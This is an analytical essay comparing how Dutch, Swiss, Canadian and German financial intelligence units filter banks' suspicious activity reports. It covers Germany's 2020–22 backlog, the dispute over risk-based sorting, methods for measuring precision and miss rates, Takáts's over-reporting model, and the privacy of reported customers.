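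FINTRAC replied that it had improved its disclosure process and analytical tools to shorten the wait in non-urgent cases. It also pointed to an evaluation by FATF (2026), whose assessors visited Canada in November 2025. Of the cases treated as urgent, 40% led to disclosures within 10 days and 60% took 11 to 30 days. So FINTRAC can work much faster when it prioritizes a case. But Chouiekh notes that FINTRAC provided no new average for all cases.

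Better software might help, but progress has been slow. In its 2022 budget, the government set aside 29.6 million Canadian dollars over five years for a new platform, and FINTRAC had spent 13.3 million by February 2026. FINTRAC also has to supervise the businesses that report to it. In 2025–26 it revoked the registrations of 82 money service businesses, up from 12 the year before (Bronskill, 2026, *Financial transactions watchdog steps up action against money service businesses*).

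### What investigators receive and how they can ask for more

| | Netherlands | Switzerland | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the unit sends | Files of suspicious transactions, with analysis in the larger ones | An analysis report | Designated information about people and transactions |
| Main recipients | Police and fiscal investigators | Prosecutors | Police, border and tax agencies, security services |
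| How investigators ask | A request for targeted analysis | A request for administrative assistance | A voluntary information record |

Dutch investigators probably get information about known suspects most easily, because the unit looks for matches without waiting for a request. A Canadian officer has to write to FINTRAC and explain the suspicion, which protects people from casual searches but forces the officer to reveal a name from an open investigation. Canadian prosecutors can ask a court to order FINTRAC to disclose information, so the unit's decision isn't always final.

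In Switzerland, MROS sends cases to prosecutors, but police can also get information from it. Swiss authorities made 498 requests in 2025, nearly three quarters of them from police. They can also check whether a name or account is on file before making a formal request. MROS also sent 490 pieces of information to supervisory and other authorities on its own initiative. The 1,375 cases include none of these exchanges, so a larger share of reports must have reached some Swiss authority than the case figures show.

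The units also differ in what they can do while investigators decide how to proceed. MROS cannot suspend a transaction or freeze an account on its own. The Dutch unit was due to receive the power to suspend transactions in July 2026, a year before EU law requires every unit in the union to have it. That power would partly answer the objection that a buffer gives criminals time to move their money, but only for transactions the unit notices in time.

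### Reports that stay in the unit

A report that a unit doesn't pass on stays in its database and may match later information, so supporters of this arrangement can argue that the unit has only postponed its decision.

The Swiss figures suggest that a report quickly becomes less likely to reach a prosecutor as it ages. The cases forwarded in 2025 used 12.6% of the reports received in 2024, but only 0.7% of those from 2023 and 0.3% of those from 2022. MROS had presumably already used the best of the older reports, and the rest may still help it answer questions from police or foreign units. But few of the reports it has passed over for two years seem to be used in a criminal case.

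In Canada, a decision to withhold a report eventually becomes permanent, because the law requires FINTRAC to destroy the identifying information in any report it has not disclosed within fifteen years.

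## What went wrong when Germany moved the filtering from police to customs?

Germany made its unit the only recipient of banks' reports before the unit had the staff, the police data or the internal checks for the job. Reports piled up in 2017 and 2018, and again from 2020 to 2022, when the unit failed to finish about 101,000 reports it had marked as relevant. German investigators, unlike British and American ones, could not search the reports themselves until August 2022 at the earliest, so they had to wait for the unit.

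### A filter where there had been none

Until June 2017 the German unit belonged to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA). Banks sent their reports both to the BKA and to the police or prosecutors in the state concerned, so investigators received every report regardless of the unit's assessment. The government then moved the unit to the customs administration, part of the finance ministry, and told banks to report only to the unit. Its staff were to analyse the reports and forward the valuable ones, so that police and prosecutors would not have to deal with a growing number of weak reports.

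The government planned about 165 posts for the new unit, far more than the BKA had given the old one. That might have been enough for the number of reports in 2017. The German Financial Intelligence Unit's annual report, *Jahresbericht 2024*, records 59,845 suspicious activity reports for 2017, but 144,005 for 2020 and 337,186 for 2022. A staff of 165 would have received more than 2,000 reports per person in 2022. The unit did grow, and had 576 permanent staff by the end of 2024.

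Part of the increase came from banks' fear of punishment. Silvia Frömbgen of the banking associations told a parliamentary hearing in September 2023 that the money laundering act listed 74 ways to incur a fine, and that people in banks could also commit a crime by recklessly overlooking money laundering (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 59. Sitzung*, 2023). She said filing a report was the only way to avoid punishment for that crime, so many banks reported whenever they were in doubt.

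The unit also lacked the access it needed to check automatically whether police had anything on a person or company in a report. Frank Buckenhofer, who spoke for the customs branch of the police union GdP, pointed out that Germany has no single police force like the Dutch one. The 16 states, the BKA, customs and the federal police each hold their own data. The Dutch unit gets four fifths of its files from matches with police data on suspects, so the German unit was sorting reports without the information the Dutch use most.

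### Osnabrück and Wirecard

The unit fell behind almost at once. *Missstände bei der Financial Intelligence Unit*, the federal government's April 2023 answer to opposition questions, acknowledges backlogs from 2017 and 2018. The unit didn't yet sort reports by risk, so those backlogs contained every unfinished report, whether valuable or not. It eventually cleared them. On 1 January 2020 it finished switching to a "risk-based approach", in which it examines in depth only the reports that pass a first sorting.

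Some of the early delays involved possible terrorist financing. In 2020, prosecutors in Osnabrück began investigating unidentified employees of the unit on suspicion of obstructing justice in office. A bank had reported payments to Africa of more than €1 million and suspected a link to arms and drug trafficking and terrorist financing. According to the prosecutors, the unit did not pass the report on, and nobody could stop the money in time. In September 2021, investigators searched the finance and justice ministries. Olaf Scholz, the finance minister, was running for chancellor, and the searches became an election issue.

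The prosecutors closed the case in 2023 without charging anyone. Under German law, an official obstructs justice only by acting intentionally or knowingly, which an analyst who can't keep up with the reports does not do. The decision therefore doesn't show that the unit had been fast enough.

Wirecard, a payment company near Munich, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. The unit had received reports about Wirecard before then but had sent few of them to police. It forwarded more after going through its database again that summer. This case is harder to judge than the one in Osnabrück. A payment company's name turns up in many reports about its customers, and most of those would not have revealed the missing money. Wirecard's auditors and the financial regulator had far more information and missed the fraud too. But Bavarian detectives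 couldn't look through the reports themselves, so they depended on the unit to notice which ones mattered.

### The 289,823 unfinished reports

Scholz assured the Bundestag's finance committee on 20 September 2021 that the unit no longer had a backlog, and the unit's management repeated this to the committee in February 2022. By then a second backlog had probably been growing for some time, though the government has classified the monthly figures.

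In October 2022 the finance ministry told the committee that the unit had not finished 100,963 reports from January 2020 to September 2022, all of which the unit had classed as relevant to risk. These were at least one in eight of the reports it received in that period. In February 2023 the ministry added another 188,860 reports whose final status was "unclear", bringing the total to 289,823. The unit planned to analyse only 58,288 of the total, about 20%, in depth.

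The opposition asked how many of the delayed reports the unit had since sent to law enforcement. The government classified the answer, saying it would reveal how the unit works, so the public can't tell whether the backlog contained many missed cases or mostly reports that no investigator would have used. Even the classified number would probably understate the damage, because a report that was valuable in 2020 may have been useless by 2023.

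The reports got stuck after the first sorting, when those marked as valuable were supposed to go straight to an analyst for closer study. The unit repeatedly told the ministry that they did, which would have ruled out a backlog. Its figures on completed reports also looked normal, so the ministry saw no reason to intervene. The government says the ministry learned otherwise on 26 August 2022, from a passing remark in a routine update on reforms that the consultancy Oliver Wyman had proposed. The opposition complained that the ministry still said nothing when committee members visited the unit on 13 September.

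Since November 2022 the unit has used a two-level process in which, according to the German federal government, every report marked as valuable goes directly into final processing. The unit had given much the same assurance before, but the ministry has now issued rules to enforce it. While the unit worked through the backlog, the ministry also required daily progress reports and brought in staff from elsewhere in customs.

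When FATF's assessors ended their visit to Germany on 19 November 2021, they knew about the backlogs of 2017 and 2018 but not about the new one. The government says in its defence that the ministry didn't know either. That does not excuse the unit, whose own staff were handling the reports. Its head, Christof Schulte, left in December 2022, after the failure to inform FATF had become public. The head of Germany's delegation to FATF later told FATF's president and secretariat about the backlog in person.

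### Must someone analyse every report?

Because of the backlog, a technical question about sorting reports became a legal dispute. German police must investigate whenever they have sufficient grounds to suspect a crime, and may not drop a case just because they are busy. The unit is not a police authority, and the two sides disagreed about whether it could leave reports without a full analysis.

Dirk Peglow of the detectives' association BDK argued at the hearing that the unit could not take a risk-based approach. In his view, the money laundering act required it to analyse every report, and the rules allowing a risk-based approach applied only to banks and other reporting entities. He thought it dangerous to justify such an approach by the number of reports, since police would never ignore cases because they had too many.

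Peglow also thought the sorting was poor. He described it as a keyword search that a project group had found ineffective. Banks often leave out important details, so a search for particular words can miss a report about a serious crime. The unit put the missed reports in a pool that it didn't analyse further, though some might have led to investigations. Buckenhofer was less opposed to sorting itself, but he wanted to know what the unit's "basic research" on each report consisted of and doubted it could be reliable without police data.

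Thomas Liebel defended the unit on behalf of BDZ, the customs workers' union, which represents many of the unit's staff. He compared a suspicious activity report to a notification under trade law, which does not accuse anyone of a crime. He said that every report gets basic research, which determines how deeply an analyst examines it, and that reports not selected for further analysis stay in the pool, where law enforcement can reach them. Liebel argued that nobody could examine hundreds of thousands of reports by hand.

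Hennie Verbeek-Kusters, then head of the Dutch unit, supported him. Her unit has always worked this way, and she believed it would miss the important reports if it tried to study all of them closely. One MP noted that 21 of the EU's 27 member states reportedly used a risk-based approach.

Liebel and Verbeek-Kusters have the better argument on whether to sort reports at all, because a unit that gives every report equal attention will reach the urgent ones late. This is roughly what happened in Germany in 2017 and 2018. But Peglow's criticism of keyword searches doesn't depend on his reading of the law, since a unit that is entitled to sort reports may still sort them badly.

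### What the law changed, and what the software does

Parliament settled the legal question in late 2023. The amended act requires the unit to base the type and extent of its analysis on the risk of money laundering or terrorist financing. An automated system filters incoming reports by criteria that the unit sets after consulting law enforcement and the federal intelligence services. The unit first set these criteria in December 2023 and evaluated the system with these agencies in May 2024.

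Police therefore have some influence over what the unit filters for, although the unit has to consult them and doesn't need their agreement. The unit may also define types of transactions that banks need not report. It had already published guidance on such cases in 2023, and it cites that guidance as the main reason reports fell from 337,186 in 2022 to 265,708 in 2024.

Much less is known about FIU Analytics, the unit's artificial intelligence software. The government told parliament that the unit had used it since late 2020 and had built it into its analysis. But the opposition quoted FATF's evaluation, which described only field trials and found that the planned improvements to automatic filtering had not happened by November 2021. If FATF was right, the software can't have done much to sort reports during the first two years of the backlog.

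The German government refused to explain how FIU Analytics worked, even in a classified answer, because criminals could adapt if the details leaked. The concern is reasonable, since someone who knows which words or amounts trigger closer scrutiny can avoid them. But the refusal left MPs unable to check the software, which the federal government's IT centre is building with an outside company that did not want to be named. Verbeek-Kusters suggested that a unit could explain its method to a parliamentary panel behind closed doors.

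The unit's annual report for 2024 describes software that detects anomalies and maps networks of people and accounts. The unit uses the software to rank and connect information, while its analysts assess sensitive cases.

### More reports in, fewer out

In 2025 the unit received many more reports and sent out considerably fewer analyses:

| Year | Suspicious activity reports received | Analysis reports sent | Ratio |
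|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 322,590 | 81,550 | 25% |
| 2024 | 265,708 | 87,731 | 33% |
| 2025 | 374,693 | 67,024 | 18% |

The 2025 figures come from *FIU Annual Report 2025*, a summary by the law blog PayTechLaw of the report the unit published in July 2026. Reports rose by 41% and analyses fell by 24%, as Boffa (2026) also noted in *Reports of suspicion surge by 40% in Germany*. As with the Swiss cases, the ratio is not a pass-through rate, and about 16% of the 2025 reports only added to cases the unit already knew about.

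Online banks and similar firms account for about two thirds of the increase. They filed 108,158 reports in 2025, up from 34,357 in 2024, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Neobanken verstärkt im Visier von Betrügern*. The unit links the large number of reports from these firms to online account opening, heavy payment traffic, customers who use cryptocurrency and greater exposure to fraud.

The unit attributes the fall in analyses to a more refined risk-based approach. It now concentrates on riskier and more complex cases, which take longer but should give investigators better intelligence. This explanation is plausible, but an overloaded unit would produce the same totals. PayTechLaw points out that the annual report doesn't cover delays or capacity limits, and that information would help show whether the unit was being more selective or was overloaded.

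A staff shortage is a weaker explanation than it used to be. The unit had 587 employees when it published the report. It received about 3.2 million transactions in 2025, only slightly more than the Dutch unit, which had about a fifth of the staff. The comparison is rough because most Dutch transactions are reported under fixed rules and need less reading.

The unit has had some success with larger investigations. In Operation Chargeback, it analysed about 14 million transactions before police in ten countries carried out raids in November 2025 and executed 21 arrest warrants. The suspects allegedly created 19 million fake online subscriptions and charged more than 4.3 million people small monthly amounts.

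But the fraud ran from 2016 to 2021, and the unit's annual report does not explain why it lasted so long despite several hundred suspicious activity reports. Some of those years overlap with the backlogs, so the two may be connected, though there is no direct evidence that they are.

### Why a dropped case doesn't prove that a report was useless

German prosecutors must tell the unit the outcome of cases in which it sent them information. In 2025 they sent 41,743 responses, and about 96% concerned proceedings they had discontinued. Only 1,669 were judgments, penalty orders (convictions without a trial), other court decisions or indictments. The unit's report for 2024 gives similar figures, with 41,821 responses and 1,625 such results.

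A dropped case may still have been useful to investigators. In the bakery example, prosecutors might close the money laundering case against the owner because they can't prove that he knew where the money came from, but they could still use his bank's report to convict the fraudsters who sent it. The Financial Intelligence Unit defends its figures by pointing out that police can use its information to investigate the original crime. The duty to investigate also adds to the number of dropped cases, because prosecutors must look into some suspicions that they would otherwise ignore.

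The remaining 4% is not a reliable measure of success either. Prosecutors report both the indictment and the outcome of a case, so one defendant may appear twice. A conviction also doesn't show that the unit's information contributed to it.

None of this shows that the 96% were useful. The unit has given examples and a general argument, but PayTechLaw found no solid data on how often the unit's analyses contribute to a successful prosecution. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of responses more than doubled, from 19,636 to 41,821, but judgments, indictments and similar results rose by only 54%, so their share of responses fell from 5.4% to 3.9%. If the unit is now choosing better cases, this share should eventually rise. It had barely changed by 2025, but many of that year's responses probably concerned analyses from earlier years.

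### Police get some access back

Since August 2022, police have been able to retrieve data from the unit automatically. By April 2023 the unit had connected 12 authorities, including the BKA, the customs investigators and the police of ten of the 16 states. Bavaria, where Wirecard had its headquarters, and Hesse, which includes the financial centre of Frankfurt, were not among the ten. The unit has since reported that manual requests are falling as more authorities connect. The domestic intelligence service may use the system too.

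Germany has thus given up part of the filter it created in 2017. The unit still chooses which cases to send, but a detective who has a name to search for can now find reports the unit did not think worth forwarding. A backlog would now do less damage, though mostly in cases where police already have a suspect.

### Filtering or Germany?

Some of these failures could happen to any unit that withholds raw reports. When such a unit falls behind, investigators have to wait, as they did in Canada, and they can't complain about a report they don't know exists. Germany's second backlog came to light through the unit's own paperwork, more than two and a half years after the first report in it arrived.

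Any filtering unit also has to judge reports before it has all the facts. In February 2024 a German bank reported a customer whom prosecutors were already investigating for tax evasion, among other things. The unit found nothing new to the authorities and did not forward the report. In July a tax office passed on an anonymous tip about a cryptocurrency scheme. Analysts went back to the bank's report, connected it with more than a dozen others and traced 44 bank accounts to the main suspect. They also discovered that several states were running parallel investigations without knowing how the money connected them. The unit's first decision was reasonable at the time, and probably only a central body would have made the later connection. But the unit corrected its decision only because someone happened to send the tip.

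Other problems were specific to Germany. Its police data are scattered because of the federal system, and the government gave the unit the job of sorting reports before giving it adequate access to those data. The number of reports grew more than fivefold between 2017 and 2022, partly because of penalties that the unit didn't control. The unit let reports pile up between two stages of its process while telling the ministry that this couldn't happen. The ministry relied on what the unit told it, and could check only the legality of the unit's analysis, not its quality.

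The Dutch example suggests that a filter can work much better than Germany's did if it can check reports against police data. It doesn't show that good data would have prevented the backlog, since the reports in the backlog had already passed the first sorting and were waiting for an analyst.

The government plans to keep the unit in customs rather than return it to the police. Under the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's February draft, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes für mehr Gerechtigkeit durch die Stärkung der Zollverwaltung* (2026), the unit would be directly under the president of the customs directorate but independent in its professional work. The draft would also improve the unit's exchange of data with other authorities and create customs teams for complex international money laundering, which would work closely with the unit. Klinger (2026) wrote in December, in *Ein schärferes Schwert für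 den Zoll*, that the government's customs bill was a central part of its plans against financial crime, but that politicians and the union thought its success would depend mainly on how it was put into practice. FATF will next evaluate Germany in 2028.

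## How can anyone tell whether a unit filters well?

Hardly anyone can currently tell whether a unit filters well, including the units themselves. Units publish how many reports they receive and pass on, and some ask police and prosecutors what they thought of the results. But to judge a filter, we also need to know how many withheld reports would have mattered to an investigator, which units can rarely find out.

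### Four things to measure

Precision is the share of the reports a unit passes on that prove useful. The miss rate is the share of all useful reports that it keeps back. Neither measure means much alone, because a unit can bring its miss rate to zero by passing on everything, and it can raise its precision by passing on only the few cases it is surest of.

Delay is the time between a bank filing a report and an investigator receiving it. It also affects the miss rate, because a report that arrives after the suspect has moved the money counts as a missed case. Canada's unit has an average delay of 112 days, so it has probably passed on some reports too late.

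The cost per useful report should include what banks spend, because the unit's own budget is a small part of the total. The Dutch unit received €15.3 million from the government in 2024, or about €130 for each transaction it declared suspicious that year. Eight Dutch banks estimated that complying with the rules cost them about €1.6 billion, according to the national audit office's *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend* ("large consequences, unknown returns"; Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026). Spread over the roughly 530,000 reports that all Dutch banks filed, that is about €3,000 each, although the money also paid for customer checks that led to no report.

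Judging how well a unit filters depends on what counts as a "useful" report. About 96% of the responses German prosecutors sent their unit in 2025 concerned dropped cases, while recipients called the intelligence actionable in 96% of the feedback they gave Canada's unit, but neither figure shows how often the reports were useful. Anyone comparing units would have to choose one definition beforehand and apply it to all of them.

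### A worked example

Suppose a unit receives 1,000,000 reports, of which 10,000 (1%) would matter to an investigator. The unit passes on 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Investigators then receive 57,500 reports, of which 8,000 matter and 49,500 don't, a precision of 14%. The unit misses the other 2,000 reports that matter.

The same filter gives very different results if the base rate, meaning the share of incoming reports that matter, is higher or lower:

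| Base rate | Reports that matter | Passed on | Of these, reports that matter | Precision | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 87,500 | 40,000 | 46% | 10,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 57,500 | 8,000 | 14% | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50,750 | 800 | 1.6% | 200 |

When the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, investigators have to read about 63 reports to find one that matters, instead of about seven, even though the unit's analysts are as good as before. To restore the old precision without missing more cases, the unit would have to let through only about a tenth as many useless reports.

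The pass-through rate falls only from 5.8% to 5.1%, so no one watching it would notice the problem. A skilled filter and a useless one can also have the same rate. A unit that picked 57,500 of the million reports at random would have the same pass-through rate as the filter in the example, but it would pass on only about 575 of the 10,000 reports that matter.

Real pass-through rates are just as hard to interpret. The Dutch unit declared 14% of reported transactions suspicious in 2020 and 3% in 2024. Over the same period, the number of reports nearly quintupled, and the number declared suspicious rose from 103,947 to 118,408. The percentages don't show whether the unit became more selective or fell behind the growing volume.

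### Why banks might report too much

A base rate can fall because banks file more weak reports. If the banks in the example reacted to a wave of fines by filing another million reports, none of which mattered, the unit would pass on 107,500 reports instead of 57,500. The number that mattered would still be 8,000, so precision would drop from 14% to 7%.

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts built a formal model of why banks would behave this way. The title refers to the tale of the boy who raised so many false alarms that people stopped listening.

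Takáts's model has one government, one bank and one money transfer, which may be money laundering. The bank can pay to examine the transfer and get a high or low warning signal, which is right more often than not but never certain. The bank then decides whether to file a report, and filing also costs it something. Takáts assumes a short report can't convey how suspicious the bank is, so the government learns only whether the bank filed.

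The government investigates reported transfers and puts less effort into investigating unreported ones. If it proves that an unreported transfer was money laundering, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer, and it can't check afterwards which signal the bank saw.

A bank that sees a low signal will therefore still file a report if

p × d × F > c

where p is the probability that the transfer is money laundering despite the low signal, d is the probability that the government would find out, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. Suppose filing costs €50 and the government would discover one in ten unreported cases. With a fine of €100,000, the bank gains by reporting any transfer with more than a 1 in 200 chance of being money laundering. With a fine of €10 million, the threshold drops to 1 in 20,000, and almost any customer could exceed that.

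Takáts's main result is that raising fines first makes reports more informative, then less. If fines are very low, the bank neither examines transfers nor files reports. In a middle range, it examines them and reports only those with a high signal, as the government would like. Above that range, it reports everything. The government then knows no more about whom to investigate than if it had received no reports, and the prosecution rate falls back to its level without them. Society is worse off than with no fines, because it has also paid for the examining and filing.

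If filing a report costs a bank very little compared with examining transfers, no fine works, because any fine large enough to make the bank examine them will also make it report them all. Takáts suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could return to the industry as a whole so that banks don't pay more overall. Takáts also concludes that fines should fall when money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder, which already makes an unreported case riskier for the bank.

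Filing reports may soon become much cheaper. The large Dutch banks said in October 2025 that they expected to cut about 2,600 anti-money-laundering jobs within two years as artificial intelligence takes over routine work, according to DutchNews' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026). Takáts had warned that new technology could lead to excessive reporting by making reports cheaper. Artificial intelligence might also help banks recognise innocent customers, which would reduce unnecessary reports.

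### Does the evidence support the model?

Takáts found that American figures from 1996 to 2004 fitted the model. Fines rose steeply, and reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and about 45,000 a year afterwards. Yet prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not they found the conduct suspicious.

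This is suggestive, but a few yearly totals can't show that excessive reporting caused the decline. Prosecutors may have had other priorities, especially after the attacks of September 2001. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of money laundering stayed roughly constant, and estimates of that amount are very uncertain.

A more careful test comes from Italy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used confidential data on inspections and on the number and quality of banks' reports. It compared changes in reporting at inspected banks with changes at other banks over the same period, which removes the effect of changes common to all banks, such as a new law. Inspections led banks to file more reports, particularly when the authorities then took some action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality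 reports.

The Italian result counts against the idea that extra pressure on banks always produces useless reports. It is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts better reporting when pressure rises from a low level. Italian banks may not have reached the point where more pressure does harm. Inspections also differ from large fines because inspectors can tell a bank what it is doing wrong.

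The model's weakest assumption is that a report tells the reader only that the bank filed it. Real reports contain names, amounts and an explanation, so a reader can often tell a strong one from a weak one. Where investigators search by name, as in the United States, even a huge number of useless reports about other people may hardly hinder them. Excessive reporting probably does more harm to a unit that has to choose among all the reports before anyone else can see them.

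### Why units don't count missed cases

Investigators test the reports a unit passes on, but usually nobody tests the ones it withholds, so the value of a withheld report remains unknown unless the customer comes to the authorities' attention in some other way. In the German cryptocurrency scheme, for example, an anonymous tip sent analysts back to a report they had set aside.

Units also lack the staff to go back over withheld reports, so those struggling to keep up with new ones are unlikely to do it. When MROS, the Swiss unit, surveyed six foreign units in the winter of 2024–25, the vast majority named growing report volumes combined with limited staff and money as a key challenge.

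Some units don't keep the necessary records. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that the Dutch unit does not record which reports its analysts have looked at, so it can't distinguish a report that an analyst judged harmless from one that nobody opened. The unit also doesn't rank by risk the reports that neither its automatic matching nor its analysts' searches bring up.

Units often don't learn the outcome even of the reports they pass on. The Swiss unit knew the status of only about half the cases it had forwarded to prosecutors from 2020 to 2023. This gap makes success rates very unreliable. If 40% of the cases with a known status had led to charges, the share for all cases could be between 20% and 70%. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because prosecutors might be more likely to report a conviction than a file they never opened.

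Complete feedback from prosecutors would show a unit's precision, but not how many worthwhile cases it failed to pass on, because prosecutors never see those.

### How a unit could count them

The most direct method is to investigate a random sample of withheld reports. In the worked example, the unit withholds 942,500 reports, of which 2,000 matter, or about one in 470. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about two of them, too few for a useful estimate. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 21, though chance could easily make it as few as 12 or as many as 30. The unit could then estimate its miss rate at between 13% and 26% (the true figure is 20%). If each report took an hour to check, the larger sample would take about six analysts a year.

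A unit could reduce the work by sampling more heavily from reports it almost forwarded. The scoring software that MROS is testing would make these reports easy to find. The sample would still need to include some reports with very low scores, in case the software is wrong about them.

An analyst who rereads a report might repeat the original mistake, so a better test would send the sampled reports to investigators, unmarked and mixed in with ordinary ones. The drawback is that police would look into some people the unit had meant to protect from scrutiny.

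The unit could also take everyone convicted of fraud in a certain year, search its database for earlier reports about them, and count how many it had passed on before police opened the case. This method is much cheaper, but it leaves out crimes the authorities never discovered, where a missed report does the most harm. Old reports may also be gone by the time of a conviction, since the Dutch unit keeps unusual transactions for only five years.

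The Dutch unit already has much of the data for a similar test, because most of its files come from matches with registered suspects. It could count how many matched reports arrived before police registered the suspect. In each such case, a bank had noticed the customer before the police did, and the report had stayed in the database. Not all of these would be missed cases, because some of the transactions may have been unrelated to the crime.

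Countries with open databases could test a filter without withholding any reports from investigators. FinCEN could apply a proposed filter to old suspicious activity reports and count how many that led to investigations would have been held back. The accuracy of the count would depend on how well agencies record which reports they used, and GAO found that most do this badly.

A much simpler check is to give two analysts the same reports and see whether they choose the same ones. Frequent disagreement would show that the selection depends heavily on who reads a report, though the check wouldn't measure the miss rate. The Dutch auditors thought selection could vary between analysts, because the unit relies on their expertise and has no manual for selecting reports.

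### What the Dutch auditors measured

The closest thing to a sample of withheld reports may be the one the Dutch auditors drew for their March 2026 report. They examined 1,015 reports that eight banks had filed on suspicion in 2023, taking more from larger banks. They had to read the reports at the unit's offices because the database is a state secret. They recorded which ones the unit had declared suspicious, so they could also have checked whether the withheld reports deserved a closer look.

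The auditors instead assessed how well the banks had written the reports. They gave each non-fraud report a score from 1 to 6, based on six checks, such as whether it was clear who was involved, why the bank had looked at the transaction and why it had decided to report it. They did not score fraud reports, since most were about the victim and many used standard wording.

Three of the five larger banks averaged 4.8 or 4.9, and the other two averaged 3.8 and 2.7. For 4.3% of the sampled reports, the auditors couldn't work out why the bank had filed them. A well-written report can still be about an innocent customer, so the scores don't measure how many reports mattered. But a unit can hardly filter well if it doesn't know what the bank found suspicious.

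The auditors also found signs of the behaviour Takáts described. Banks sometimes filed many reports in a short time, often on a single day. At one large bank, the average score was considerably lower during such a peak, mainly because the bank used standard texts with no real explanation. The bank appeared to be trying to meet a deadline agreed with the Dutch central bank, which supervises how banks comply with the rules. In the inspections the auditors studied, the central bank checked only whether a bank had filed a report, not what was in it. Banks therefore had more reason to file on time than to write a useful report.

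Banks don't get much help from the unit either. One relationship manager gives feedback to the entire banking sector, and the unit says the law bars it from explaining why it declared a particular transaction suspicious. It checks whether a report meets the minimum legal requirements but doesn't analyse its quality.

The unit's statistics on money laundering are unreliable too. When an analyst labels a file "money laundering", the unit counts every transaction in it as money laundering in its annual figures, even if some concern something else. By this count, money laundering made up 33% to 67% of suspicious transactions, depending on the year. The auditors thought the variation might reflect how many money laundering files the unit had taken up rather than what banks had reported.

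The Algemene Rekenkamer concluded that the Dutch system was not effective or efficient enough and that its results were unknown. It did not examine what investigators did with the unit's files, which a 2022 audit had covered. The ministers of finance and justice agreed that the system had not worked well in recent years and said they wanted to know more about its results. But their 2025 reform programme had dropped an earlier plan to set measurable goals. Officials, banks and the unit were meeting every month to discuss how to measure effectiveness, but had not yet agreed on how to define it.

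### Comparing countries

The best-known international figure dates from 2017, when Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated that about a tenth of suspicious activity reports were investigated further. Whether a tenth is too little depends on the base rate, though people often take the figure as proof that most reports are useless. In the worked example only 1% of reports matter, so investigating a tenth would be more than enough if police chose the right ones. The share investigated also depends on how many investigators a country has.

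The national pass-through rates from Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland are newer, but they can't replace Europol's figure because each unit counts different things.

FATF's evaluations come closer to a real comparison. FATF rates each country's effectiveness in eleven areas, including financial intelligence, as high, substantial, moderate or low, and treats moderate and low as inadequate. Its current round puts more weight on how well a system works in practice. In its May 2026 report, MROS listed Malaysia, Belgium, Singapore, Italy and Austria as the countries evaluated by then, and thought their results suggested that FATF had become stricter.

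The evaluation of Switzerland shows how FATF arrives at a rating. Six to eight experts from other member countries first review the country's laws and other documents in late 2026, then spend three weeks there in early summer 2027 interviewing officials and financial firms. They use case studies of successful cooperation and statistics such as the numbers of reports, analyses and convictions. Member countries then negotiate and adopt the final report, which is due in February 2028.

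Experts who can question both a unit and the police will notice things a pass-through rate doesn't show, such as investigators who ignore what they receive. But none of these statistics counts useful reports that a unit withheld. A country also has little reason to offer its failures as case studies, since a poor evaluation can put it on a public list that makes foreign banks treat it as a higher risk. The rating also covers how the whole country uses financial intelligence, so a country whose police search the reports themselves could do well even if its unit filters nothing.

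Assessors also depend on what a unit tells them, which is how FATF's team came to miss Germany's second backlog.

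## Does the buffer protect the people who are reported?

A buffer can shield reported people from police attention, but it does little to prevent the other harms of being reported. A customer whose bank reports him may lose his account and stay in a government database for years. He usually can't see the report or correct a mistake in it.

### What a report can cost the customer

Suppose the baker in the invented case is honest. The foreign companies bought a recipe that he had developed with a partner abroad, and the partner received most of the money. If the baker lives in Switzerland, the unit's analysts may see nothing worth sending to a prosecutor, in which case no detective will read about his bank's suspicion. In the United States or Australia, an official who looks him up about something else can find the bank's report. Such reports do not necessarily indicate wrongdoing, and few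 lead to inquiries, as CNN's *Treasury Department says it will 'fully cooperate'* (2025) points out. But an officer who has read one may be less inclined to believe him. Open access can also help an innocent customer, because investigators use the reports to rule people out too.

The bank decides whether to close the baker's account, so a buffer can't keep it open. Swiss banks close many accounts over suspicions that the unit has not passed on. A filtering unit may make a closure more likely. The head of the Dutch unit told the 2023 Bundestag hearing that businesses are automatically told when the unit forwards one of their reports, unless the prosecutor objects. A bank that gets such a notice has good reason to drop the customer. It gets no notice clearing the other customers it reported, and the Dutch unit could hardly send one, because it does not record which reports its analysts have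 read.

The ban on tipping off customers about a report also stops them from explaining themselves. FinCEN has exempted suspicious activity reports from the American privacy law that lets people see and amend federal records about themselves. In some EU countries, customers can ask the data protection authority to check their file, but the authority may tell them only that it has done so.

Many people named in these reports are not suspects. Most of the Dutch fraud reports that auditors examined were about the victim. The House Judiciary Committee's *Financial Surveillance in the United States* (2024) quotes Peter Sullivan, a former FBI official who worked with banks, who said he had seen many reports that named more than one person.

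### American bank records and the Fourth Amendment

American customers have almost no constitutional protection for their bank records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), Treasury agents suspected Mitch Miller of running an untaxed whiskey still. They used subpoenas to get his cheques, deposit slips and statements from two banks, which did not tell him. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, gave Miller no protected interest in these records. It reasoned that the records belonged to the banks, and that a customer who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that it will tell the government.

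Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Congress softened it in 1978 with a law that often requires federal agencies to notify customers before obtaining their bank records, but the law exempts suspicious activity reports.

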